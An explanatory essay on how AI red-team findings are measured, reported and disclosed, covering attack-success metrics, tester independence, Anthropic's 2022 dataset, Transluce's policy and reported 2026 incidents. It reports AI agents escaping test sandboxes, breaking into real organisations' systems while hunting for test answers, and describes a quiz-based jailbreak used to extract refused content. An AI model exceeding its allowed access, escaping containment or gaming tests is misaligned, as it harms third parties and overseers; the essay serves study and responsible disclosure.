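# Publishing AI red-team findings: who benefits and who checks the results

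## What a red-team finding is and where findings are published

Red teaming is the practice of attacking or probing an AI system to find harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour. Red teamers may work for the company that built the system, a government institute, a university or a nonprofit, or they may work independently. They increasingly use other AI models to carry out the attacks. A finding is a claim that a particular system, named or anonymised, fails in a described way. Developers and outside testers publish some of their findings and keep the rest private, and readers who want to rely on a published finding almost never witnessed the test.

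The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security then borrowed the term for teams that imitate a real attacker against a particular network. In AI, the term is used more loosely. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods but acknowledged that the field had no best practices for it. Many people use "AI red team" to mean any group that tries to make a model produce outputs it is not supposed to.

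AI systems usually have safeguards, which are measures meant to stop them from giving harmful help. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes several for its Claude Fable 5: safety training of the model itself, separate AI classifiers that detect and block dangerous uses, controls on access, and offline monitoring. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. A finding can also be a failure that occurs without a jailbreak, such as a model inventing a medicine dose in answer to an ordinary question.

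### From prompt to published sentence

Suppose an online bookshop instructs its chatbot, ShelfBot, never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A tester asks who the murderer is in a well-known book, and ShelfBot declines to say. The tester then asks for a quiz, with an answer key, for a reading group whose members have all finished the book. The answer to question six names the murderer, but a single exchange like this is still only an anecdote.

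To turn this into a finding, the tester needs a judge, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, and the judge needs a rule. The right rule isn't obvious. Suppose the tester tries the quiz request on 20 novels, five times each, in a new conversation every time. In 37 of the 100 conversations ShelfBot's answer key names a murderer, but in nine of those it names the wrong character. A judge deciding whether the chatbot broke its instruction might well count all 37 as failures, while one deciding whether the book is now spoiled will count only the 28 correct answers. The attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, is therefore 37 or 28 per cent, depending on the rule. If the 28 correct answers fall across 16 of the 20 novels, a tester who counts a novel as spoiled once any of its five tries succeeds can report 80 per cent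 from the same transcripts.

Large exercises involve the same choices. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, generated 22,500 attacks, too many for people to read, so they had a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score each reply on a ten-point scale. They counted a score of 6 or more as a success. Some of the target models' replies were unusable, which left 20,812 to analyse. The paper's attack success rates depend on both the cut-off and that smaller total.

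"ShelfBot gives away endings" would be a true sentence and a nearly useless one. A version that a stranger could check is longer:

> On 3 March 2026 two testers used ShelfBot 2.1 through the shop's public website, with its default settings. They asked for a reading-group quiz with answers on each of 20 novels, in five new conversations per novel. ShelfBot named the right murderer in 28 of the 100 conversations. When they asked directly who the murderer was, it gave the right name in none of 100. Two people who knew the books judged every reply and counted only correct names. The prompts, the list of novels, the full replies and the testers' instructions are attached.

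Uncertainty about each of these details has caused trouble with real systems. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable carries strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that anyone may use it. A jailbreak "of the model" could therefore mean a jailbreak of either product. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reports that the original Fable 5 automatically falls back to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in sensitive areas, so a tester who types a question into Fable may be reading another model's answer. Developers consulted by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues for *FLARE-AI* (2026) said that to repair a fault they need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location. Most of the 12 reporting systems that the team compared collect the model's name but either omit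 the other details or leave them to an open text box.

The ShelfBot report includes the direct question as a comparison. Without it, a reader could not tell whether the quiz got past a safeguard or the safeguard never worked. The judge matters because people can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek covered one such dispute. Soon after Fable 5's launch, there were public allegations of a prompt-based jailbreak, and Anthropic disputed them. Outsiders can settle a dispute like this only if they know what each side would accept as a jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has published a draft of one.

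### What a finding can and cannot show

One genuine transcript is enough for the ShelfBot report to establish that a failure exists. Later good behaviour does not undo that finding, though the shop may repair the fault. Red teaming cannot prove that a model has no weaknesses, and CSET would have readers treat the results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". CSET describes the usual mistake as treating an indicator as a guarantee. A company that promises to red-team a model for safety is promising to try to measure how safe the model is, but its audience often hears an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards.

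A hundred failed attacks are some evidence of safety, but less than one would hope. If an attack worked 3 per cent of the time, the chance of 100 independent failures in a row would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5 per cent. ShelfBot withstood the direct question 100 times in a row, which is decent evidence that the question's true success rate is below about 3 per cent. But that bound applies only to the direct question, and the quiz succeeded 28 times. Real attackers choose their attack rather than drawing one at random from those the red team thought of.

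The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes from experience that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources, so finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low. A low count also depends partly on what the testers were told to look for. In simulations by Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 13.9 per cent of attacks on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3 per cent succeeded when they named making one particular poison. The attacker and target were the same in both cases.

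A system card, or model card, is the document in which a developer describes a model, its intended use and its test results. In its system card of September 2026, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 "did not find any instances of sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance. This describes only what the monitoring found, so a reader cannot conclude from it that the model does not sandbag.

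A genuine failure in a red-team test does not establish how much harm would follow. CSET gives the example of a cyberattacker with access to a powerful language model. How much the model helps depends on the attacker's expertise, how they use the model and the network they are attacking, and a test of the model alone leaves out the network.

### Who did the testing

Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, classifies testers by their distance from the developer. First-party testing is done by the developer itself. For instance, OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Longpre acknowledges that in-house teams have expertise and deep access. But in this example OpenAI both built and tested the model, and an outsider who wanted to check the score would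 need the requests, the number of tries at each and the rule for what counts as a refusal.

Second-party testing is done by outsiders whom the developer engages or gives special access. Longpre's examples are the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's red-teaming network. The Mythos 5.1 system card includes a recent finding of this kind. During external testing, a partner observed the model exploiting a vulnerability in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reading files outside. Anthropic wrote the published account, rated the incident as low severity, and says it reported the incident for transparency.

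Third-party testers act independently of the developer. For example, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from an outside institute, covers 7,826 harmful requests and has a panel of three judge models vote on every apparent success. Longpre and colleagues credit independent testers with greater numbers, wider coverage, speed and freedom from conflicts of interest. These testers typically lack inside access.

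Not everyone uses these terms this way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) uses "third-party" for evaluators who work with access the developer has granted, including METR, an evaluation organisation that piloted the first "embedded" assessment of frontier AI in March 2026. The Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to "retain a third party" for a yearly audit. Longpre would call both arrangements second-party. Because the label on a report is unreliable, it is safer to ask who granted the access and who paid.

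### Where findings appear

Red-team findings are published in several places, and each leaves out different details. Developers mainly use system cards, which cover a lot of testing in little space. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) criticizes these cards for varying substantially in how they describe outside involvement and for often omitting details of method. Shorter announcements give even less detail. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI says that the model responds more safely than its predecessor to requests drawn from real use and from human red teaming, and refers readers to the system card for more.

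Research papers generally give the fullest account of method, though the system may have changed by the time anyone reads them. Datasets contain the attacks, sometimes with the replies and the judges' labels. ShelfBot's would have a hundred rows, and the nine wrong names would carry whichever label the rule assigned. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) compares the major datasets on, among other things, how their makers generated and annotated the material and how they defined harm, which a user needs to know before reusing the labels. A leaderboard, which ranks systems by score, would show only ShelfBot's 28, and it is hard to tell whether that number can be meaningfully compared with another system's. Organisers of public exercises publish event reports, as they did after the 2023 exercise at the hacker convention DEF CON, and outside evaluators post studies on their own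 sites.

Many findings take none of these routes. According to Longpre, users, journalists and researchers who come across a failure tend to keep quiet because they don't know where to report it, email a single company, or post it on social media to avoid being scooped. Formal reporting channels exist, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same weakness. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database accept reports about any system.

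### The 2024 survey and later work

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed red teaming soon after it became a matter of policy, with eight mentions in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They examined 104 research papers and six real exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Claude and various models at DEF CON. They found no shared definition of red teaming and no standard for reporting it. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and only one of those three released its full dataset, of 38,961 attacks. Reports tended to state what crowdworkers earned but not what expert teams cost. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision against releasing the model, and it was often unclear whether the developer had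 dealt with the problem.

The six cases come from news stories and public reports, so they are direct evidence of what is reported publicly, but they are a small sample and reveal little about what companies do in private. The researchers concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". They drew up a bank of questions for organisers to answer: which version they tested, what safeguards were already in place, who was on the team and with what instructions, who may see the results, and why they are withholding anything.

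In later work, Majumdar and colleagues object that most exercises test a model by itself, when failures also come from the software, users and organisation around it. They want red teams to test the whole system as well as the model, from the first idea to retirement. Such a team would question early design choices, such as why a bookshop needs a chatbot that knows how the books end. They also call for standard templates for reporting flaws. The wider scope is sensible as engineering, but it makes a company's statement that it "red-teamed" its product, without further detail, even less informative. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, would instead make AI red teaming part of cybersecurity red teaming, which is older and has formal rules of engagement and established procedures for disclosure. They draw on a review of 99 AI papers and 69 cybersecurity papers.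 None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a security team would normally settle scope and rules, and none of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component.

The definition remains unsettled. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated methods have blurred the line between red teaming and ordinary safety benchmarks. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified thirteen ways in which the instructions differ. Some instructions are a bare request to "make the AI behave badly", while others give hundreds of words of rules and strategies. In their simulations, the kind of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the target model. A typical change in the harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of model shifted them by about 1.31.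 The attackers were AI models, and the main experiment used only one of them against five open-weight targets, so the exact factors may not carry over to human teams. The researchers call results without their instructions "uninterpretable". Some teams publish their instructions in full, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention red teaming without describing the instructions. Where the exact wording is too risky to release, Feffer, Qian and colleagues ask teams to describe the instructions along the thirteen dimensions instead.

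## Deciding whether to publish: what each party gains and loses

A developer that finds a failure in its own model can fix it without telling anyone. Publishing the finding takes staff time, gives journalists material for critical coverage and may help attackers. Some developers publish anyway. In 2022, Anthropic explained at unusual length why it was releasing its red-team data.

### Anthropic's reasons in 2022

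*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to get harmful or offensive replies from twelve versions of Anthropic's chat model. Anthropic put the resulting 38,961 attacks online, with ratings of how well each had worked.

An appendix to the paper gives the arguments for and against release. In favour, the team thought that everyone would learn about failures sooner if developers shared them, and that outsiders could use the attacks to build safety classifiers or automate red teaming. Few others could afford to collect such data, since the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. The team also considered the release a public good, in keeping with Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to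 a public purpose as well as to profit.

The team noted that releasing the data carried several risks. People could train harmful models on it or be upset by reading it, and attackers might learn of unknown weaknesses in deployed systems. The filter might also have missed some personal information. The team expected that people might pick out the nastiest examples and cause the company "negative press". Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that most organisations that red-team have "strong counter-incentives" to sharing what they find, partly because the data may be embarrassing. They consulted academics and representatives of three companies deploying language models, most of whom favoured release, but still regretted making the decision largely on their own.

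Critics of the AI companies allege that they report what benefits them and publish safety reports to reassure the public and shareholders. The 2022 release gives this view some support. Anthropic had already used the attacks in its own research before releasing them. Crowdworkers aimed nearly half of them, 17,739, at a single model because the company needed examples to train the system that scores replies for harm. The main result was also flattering to Anthropic. Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's choices between replies, became harder to attack as they grew larger, and the other types did not. Anthropic presented this result in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a short policy memo with the same title as the paper, and urged developers to red-team regularly. This would require little extra of Anthropic, which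 was already doing so.

None of this contradicts the stated reasons, and it is hard to think of evidence that would let an outsider tell the two accounts apart. Motive also matters less for a dataset than for a score alone, since anyone can open the files and read the failures. It is harder to learn from the files what the team left out. In this case, Ganguli and colleagues volunteered that staff had found, in informal testing, a class of successful role-play attacks that does not appear in the dataset.

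### The same attacks as a fixed test

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models later built some of the transcripts into HELM Safety, a leaderboard of safety tests. The catalogue entry *Anthropic Red Team*, from the Stanford lab AIMS, lists 995 items and results for 81 models, with a classifier judging whether each reply is safe. AIMS marks the test as saturated, meaning that leading models score so close to the top that the results barely distinguish them.

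The reuse also changed what the attacks measure. In 2022, crowdworkers could adapt each message to the model's previous reply, but HELM gives every model the same stored text. A good score therefore shows that a model withstood attacks written for the models of 2022. Its developer may also have trained it on those attacks, which would be legitimate, since Anthropic intended them to be used partly to make models safer. But a buyer can't tell from the score whether the model has become harder to attack in general or has only learned to handle these attacks. If Anthropic had kept the attacks private, they would probably have stayed useful as a secret test for longer, but nobody else could have studied them.

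### The disclosures of July 2026

Four years later, the companies' own tests produced a different sort of finding. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. During an internal test of hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced, the models had left the test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems, looking for the test's answers.

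OpenAI said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand the incident and to show what models could now do. The company could also expect some commercial benefit, because an account of models escaping containment can advertise their capabilities. In the same post, it said the models involved had "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models for defensive work.

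The disclosure quickly brought OpenAI bad publicity. Fortune (2026) called it "terrifying" on 22 July and asked whether it would finally lead to safety regulation. Two days later, another Fortune (2026) story covered demands from AI executives for more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also wanted the details released, along with $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The technical report came out in late August and brought OpenAI more bad publicity. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

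OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

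The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Without OpenAI's post, Anthropic and all three organisations might have remained unaware of the incidents. This is good evidence, though from a single sequence of events, that one company's disclosure can benefit people who have no dealings with it.

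Anthropic benefited from publishing second because it could contrast its incidents with OpenAI's. It commended OpenAI for publishing and then listed the differences, nearly all of which reflected well on Anthropic. For instance, it had found the problem through a proactive review, and its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real. The press was less interested in these differences. Fortune (2026) opened its story by reporting that Anthropic's models had "hacked into three other organizations", and mentioned OpenAI's incident in the same sentence.

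Publishing within a week also made the findings less accurate. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It attributed the miss to the volume of transcripts and its desire to disclose quickly. Staff found the incident while preparing material for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

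Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, blaming the test setup more than the models' dispositions, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. After closer study, the company concluded that the models had explained away considerable evidence that it was real, and that it should not have made "such strong claims" from their written reasoning alone. The first account therefore gave too low a count and interpreted the models' behaviour too favourably. Publishing later might have avoided both errors, but the affected organisations would have waited longer for a public explanation, and other laboratories would have been warned later.

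The next disclosure came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that on 28 July its security team had noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and had traced this to agents under test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the public report to 4 August. AISI's own monitoring caught the problem, whereas OpenAI's disclosure had led to the discovery at Anthropic. That disclosure may still have made it easier for AISI to publish, since two companies had just admitted to something similar.

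### What publication means for everyone else

A rival developer can learn from published findings with less work than the publisher put in. Anthropic's search is the clearest case, and any company can train on the 2022 attacks. The rival also shares some of the risk if its models have the published weakness, and it may face pressure to report on its own models. Comparisons between developers can help or hurt it. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the British figures. Across 122 runs with several models, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would prefer the lower count, although readers can't compare the models' rates without knowing how many runs each had.

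Developers fear that publication will reveal trade secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish. Weeks earlier, both companies had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence. One worry was that staff working inside a laboratory could carry its information to a competitor. That worry is reasonable, but another person told Reuters that what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Redacting a finding on commercial grounds may therefore remove information needed to judge that risk.

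For nonprofits and university groups, published findings are the main product of their work. Data from developers can save them a great deal of money, as the HELM test illustrates. Publishing their own criticism is riskier, because they may depend on the developer for future access. Even without an explicit threat, they can see that a harsh report might end that access. Reuters notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Huo (2026) reports similar questions about the field's independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, as the two companies expand their work with outside testers.

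Firms that sell testing have a more complicated interest in publishing. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release and runs public contests in which people compete to break them. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for the October 2026 contest. The public contests attract new testers, and Gray Swan can invite the best to do paid testing. It also runs private contests, whose participants sign nondisclosure agreements. Scale AI likewise publishes model rankings and sells evaluation services.

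Such a firm benefits when its published results make models look breakable, because that gives companies a reason to hire it, but some of the companies that built those models are its customers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first contest, in 2024, open models from Chinese laboratories often succumbed within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. That may well be true, but the comparison favors two of Gray Swan's clients, and a reader would want the attempts and timings before relying on it. Other people's disclosures can also hurt a testing firm. Anthropic named Irregular as the partner whose test environment was where its three July incidents began, and blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies for leaving internet access open.

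Buyers and users gain evidence to help them choose a system, and occasionally learn something more urgent, such as that a model has been inside their network. They lose when they mistake a favourable result for a guarantee. An organisation that a model has harmed also has an interest in not being identifiable. Anthropic promised to publish one of the July transcripts, lightly redacted, and held back the rest, citing the protection of the affected organisations. This left other readers with less to check.

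Governments gain evidence for making rules. For AISI, publishing is also part of its purpose, because it exists to bring risks to light before they reach the public. Its August report was more awkward to publish because the institute's own testing had let agents act against real people and organisations. But AISI asks companies to be candid about their failures, so it would have had trouble explaining why it kept quiet about its own.

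Attackers may gain a working attack if the report includes enough detail. They can also lose one if the report leads a developer to fix the vulnerability.

### Why silence should look suspicious, and often doesn't

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument suggesting that sellers will reveal even bad news about their products without anyone forcing them to. Economists call the process unravelling. Applied to red teaming, the argument needs the following premises:

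1. Every developer has a test result, and buyers know that it has one.
2. Publishing the result costs next to nothing.
3. Buyers can verify a published result, so a developer may stay silent but can't lie.
4. Buyers agree on which results are better, and they draw the right conclusion from silence.

Suppose five developers have attack success rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent on the same test. If all of them stay silent, a buyer who knows the five figures but not which belongs to whom will assume the average, 30 per cent, for each. The developers with 10 and 20 per cent can look better by publishing. The average among the silent three is then 40, so the developer with 30 per cent publishes too. The average of the remaining two is 45, so the developer with 40 per cent also publishes. The last developer may as well publish, because the buyer can already infer that its rate is 50 per cent.

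The argument is valid, but a modest harm from publishing is enough to stop the process partway. If publishing hurts a developer as much as appearing 8 points worse would, the developers with 10, 20 and 30 per cent still publish. The developer with 40 per cent would improve its standing by only 5 points, from 45 to 40, so it stays silent, and buyers cannot tell it from the worst developer.

The drawbacks of publishing are unlikely to be small, or equal for every developer. The expense is the lesser drawback, since a developer that has run a test has already paid most of it. Ganguli and colleagues also expected bad press and possible misuse, and the companies negotiating with evaluators in 2026 feared for their trade secrets. Worse results attract more press coverage, so publication probably most harms the developers whose results the public most needs to see.

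The assumption that buyers know who has a result is also weak. Until late July 2026, Anthropic had said nothing about its models breaking into real companies. It wasn't concealing the incidents; it had the transcripts but hadn't searched them for such break-ins. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers can hide bad news when buyers can't tell whether the sellers have any news. A developer that would rather not publish an embarrassing finding therefore has an incentive not to look for one.

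Verification is difficult even when the publisher is honest. Readers of Anthropic's July post could not have known that a fourth incident was missing, and they could do little to test the company's explanation of its models' behavior. Anthropic, which had the transcripts, made both corrections itself. Developers also don't usually report results on one agreed test, as the example assumes they do. Results can't be ranked from 10 to 50 when they depend on different attacks, numbers of tries and judges.

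The July 2026 coverage was about the companies that had disclosed something. Journalists can write about three disclosed incidents, but they have nothing to report about a laboratory that never searched its transcripts. Buyers who learn about models from the news may therefore think worse of a company that searched its transcripts than of one that didn't.

The argument is stronger when outsiders already know about an incident. Once Hugging Face had publicly described the intrusion and was working with OpenAI's security team, OpenAI could expect the source to become public eventually. Having stayed silent would then have looked very bad, and OpenAI published within days.

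### Publishing only the good results

Withholding all results is rarer than withholding some. Suppose the bookshop tests its chatbot, ShelfBot, with ten kinds of attack, using 100 conversations for each, and ShelfBot spoils 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 28, 31 and 36 endings. The overall attack success rate is 16 per cent. If the shop publishes only the first four tests, it can truthfully report an average of 4.5 per cent and attach every prompt and transcript from them. Someone who reruns those tests will probably get much the same figures.

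A suspicious reader who knows that the shop ran ten tests will assume that each of the six missing results was at least as bad as the worst published one, 8 per cent. That puts the average at 6.6 per cent or more, which is still well below the true average but closer to it than 4.5 per cent. The reader can only make this estimate by knowing how many tests there were.

Choosing which results to publish can mislead readers even when nobody chooses easy attacks. If an attack works 10 per cent of the time, a test of 20 independent tries will produce no successes about 12 per cent of the time. A team that runs the test eight times has roughly a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one test with no successes. It could publish only that test and describe it accurately. It might do so innocently, having decided that the earlier runs were only practice.

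Readers outside a company generally have no list of the tests it ran. The 2022 dataset is better than most in this respect because its makers mentioned the role-play attacks they left out, though they didn't say how many there were. A developer could do more by publishing a list of planned tests beforehand and then reporting on each one, including those it abandoned. It could disclose that it had tried an attack while keeping the dangerous details private.

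### Whether company reports support their conclusions

Publishing more results would not address one complaint from critics. In 2025 they argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were reporting tests of dangerous capabilities without explaining how the results supported the companies' conclusions. These tests measure what a model can do for someone trying to cause harm, rather than whether its safeguards hold, but readers face a similar problem with both. The critics pointed out that OpenAI's o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on most of the biology tests the company reported, and that OpenAI had not said why it still considered the model below its threshold for high risk. They also objected that Google DeepMind gave results from multiple-choice biology tests without human scores for comparison, and that the three companies generally did not make clear what results would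 have changed their conclusions.

The critics also suspected that the companies were not trying hard enough to get dangerous behaviour out of their models. In one of their examples, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, counting a single attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. A developer that wants to show its model is safe benefits when weak testing produces a low score, just as ShelfBot's owners would have benefited from a short list of attacks.

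A threshold for danger involves judgement, and no single score settles it, but a company can still explain its judgement and say which results would have changed its decision. Anthropic has since accepted part of the criticism in practice. After the 2026 incidents, it admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it added tests for the behaviour. It also said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models, with criteria for what to report and when.

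Outsiders who test a model themselves may also catch a developer that misdescribes it, but only if they can use the model. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted its own researchers' access to it.

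## Deciding what to release, to whom and when

A team that has decided to publish a finding still has to choose how much of it to release and whom to tell first. Suppose ShelfBot, the bookshop's chatbot, runs on Quill, a model that the shop rents from another company. The testers who got murderers' names by asking for a quiz discover that the trick works on much more than novels. Quill refuses to explain how to write ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but it will write a quiz on the subject with a full answer key.

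The testers should first ask whether the details are dangerous. They can publish the quiz on detective novels in full, since at worst it would give away a plot, but publishing the ransomware quiz would give a working attack to anyone with access to Quill.

Next, the testers need to know who can fix the problem. The bookshop could stop ShelfBot from writing quizzes, but only Quill's developer can retrain the model or add a filter for all its customers. A pharmacy and a bank may also have built chatbots on Quill, and the trick may work on other developers' models. All of these companies would benefit from a warning, but anyone the testers warn could leak the attack.

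The testers then have to decide how long to wait before publishing, and what to publish if nobody has fixed the problem by then. They should settle the second question early, because a developer that expects them to stay silent until it acts has little reason to hurry.

### How software disclosure works, and where AI differs

Software security has a routine for these decisions, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a bug reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company reproduces the bug, works out which versions contain it and writes a patch. The two sides agree on a date, often within about 90 days, for the company to release the patch and the researcher to publish the details. Anyone who installs the patch is safe from the published attack. If the company does nothing, the researcher can publish once the deadline passes.

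AI testers have had to improvise when disclosing flaws. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, compared disclosure in software and AI. Carlini had started out testing software, where rules settled whom to tell and when. With AI models, he wrote a research paper and posted it online. He said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that other companies use through a programming interface, because the flaw affects all of those companies as well as the model's developer.

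Random outputs make it harder for a developer to confirm a report. If the ransomware quiz works 2 per cent of the time, a developer who tries it ten times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it work, and may close the report in good faith. Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told the workshop that it is also hard to identify the harm an AI system causes and the mechanism behind it, which makes the harm difficult to mitigate.

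The flaw may also have no patch. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of a program, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Quill's developer could train it to refuse quizzes about ransomware, but an attacker might then ask for the same information in a crossword. A filter that blocked the whole subject would also block people who defend hospitals against ransomware. If anyone can download the model, no fix will reach the copies that people already have.

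Finally, one attack may work on many companies' models. This happens in software too, when many programs use the same faulty component, but the component's maintainer can usually patch it for everyone. Two AI models vulnerable to the same attack may share no code, so each developer has to find its own fix. The first developer to announce a fix may also show attackers what to try on other companies' models.

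Some security specialists think the differences are smaller than this suggests. Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, told the workshop that finding vulnerabilities in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Lauren McIlvenny, of Carnegie Mellon University's AI security response team, estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the AI vulnerabilities McIlvenny had seen. Many of these flaws are in the ordinary software around a model, where the usual routine should work well, though it works less well for the quiz trick, which exploits the model's own behaviour.

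Waiting for a fix is risky too, because someone else may find the attack. If a hostile person has a 1 per cent chance each day of discovering the quiz trick, the chance is about 13 per cent over two weeks and 45 per cent over 60 days. Nobody knows the real daily figure, but it is presumably higher for a quiz, which a person could think of unaided, than for a long string of gibberish that only a computer search would find.

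### Transluce's disclosure policy

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* adapts the software routine to AI. Transluce is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the first version of its policy dates from 27 August 2026. It wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators that requires them to publish one. The policy divides findings into "security vulnerabilities" and "behavioral flaws". A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

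1. It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
2. Malicious actors could exploit it, gaining meaningful help, and this could reasonably lead to concrete harm in the near term.
3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before telling the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing. It may agree to a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. When it has reason to think other systems share the vulnerability, it may also warn their developers and the platforms that host the affected system.

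Most other problems with a model's behaviour count as behavioural flaws. Transluce's examples include sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear), deception, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose these flaws and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether temporary secrecy would help or harm the public. The category does not indicate severity, since grooming a child is more harmful than most software bugs.

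The quiz trick is probably a security vulnerability. It clearly meets the first two conditions, and Transluce names "universal jailbreaks", which work across many topics, as an example of the category. The third condition is more doubtful. Quill's developer could block requests for quizzes and call that a specific fix. A sceptic would answer that Quill's real flaw is treating a dangerous request as harmless once it looks educational, which nobody knows how to fix. Transluce presumably accepts the narrower kind of fix, since it includes universal jailbreaks in the category.

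Quill's developer would therefore hear first, and the public would usually hear within 60 days. Transluce could leave out the ransomware instructions and some of the prompts. The withheld prompts would also let Transluce check a claimed fix later with attacks the developer had never seen.

Flattery calls for different treatment. Suppose novelists paste their first chapters into ShelfBot, which tells nearly all of them that publishers will fight over the book, and one of them pays to print 3,000 copies. This is a behavioural flaw, because it harms people without an attacker exploiting it. Retraining might reduce it, but perhaps not within a few weeks. Publishing the finding would alert novelists to get a second opinion and give attackers nothing useful, so Transluce's criteria favour publishing at once. The shop might complain if it learned of the problem from a newspaper. Giving it a few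 days' notice would do readers little harm, but two months' notice would be hard to justify.

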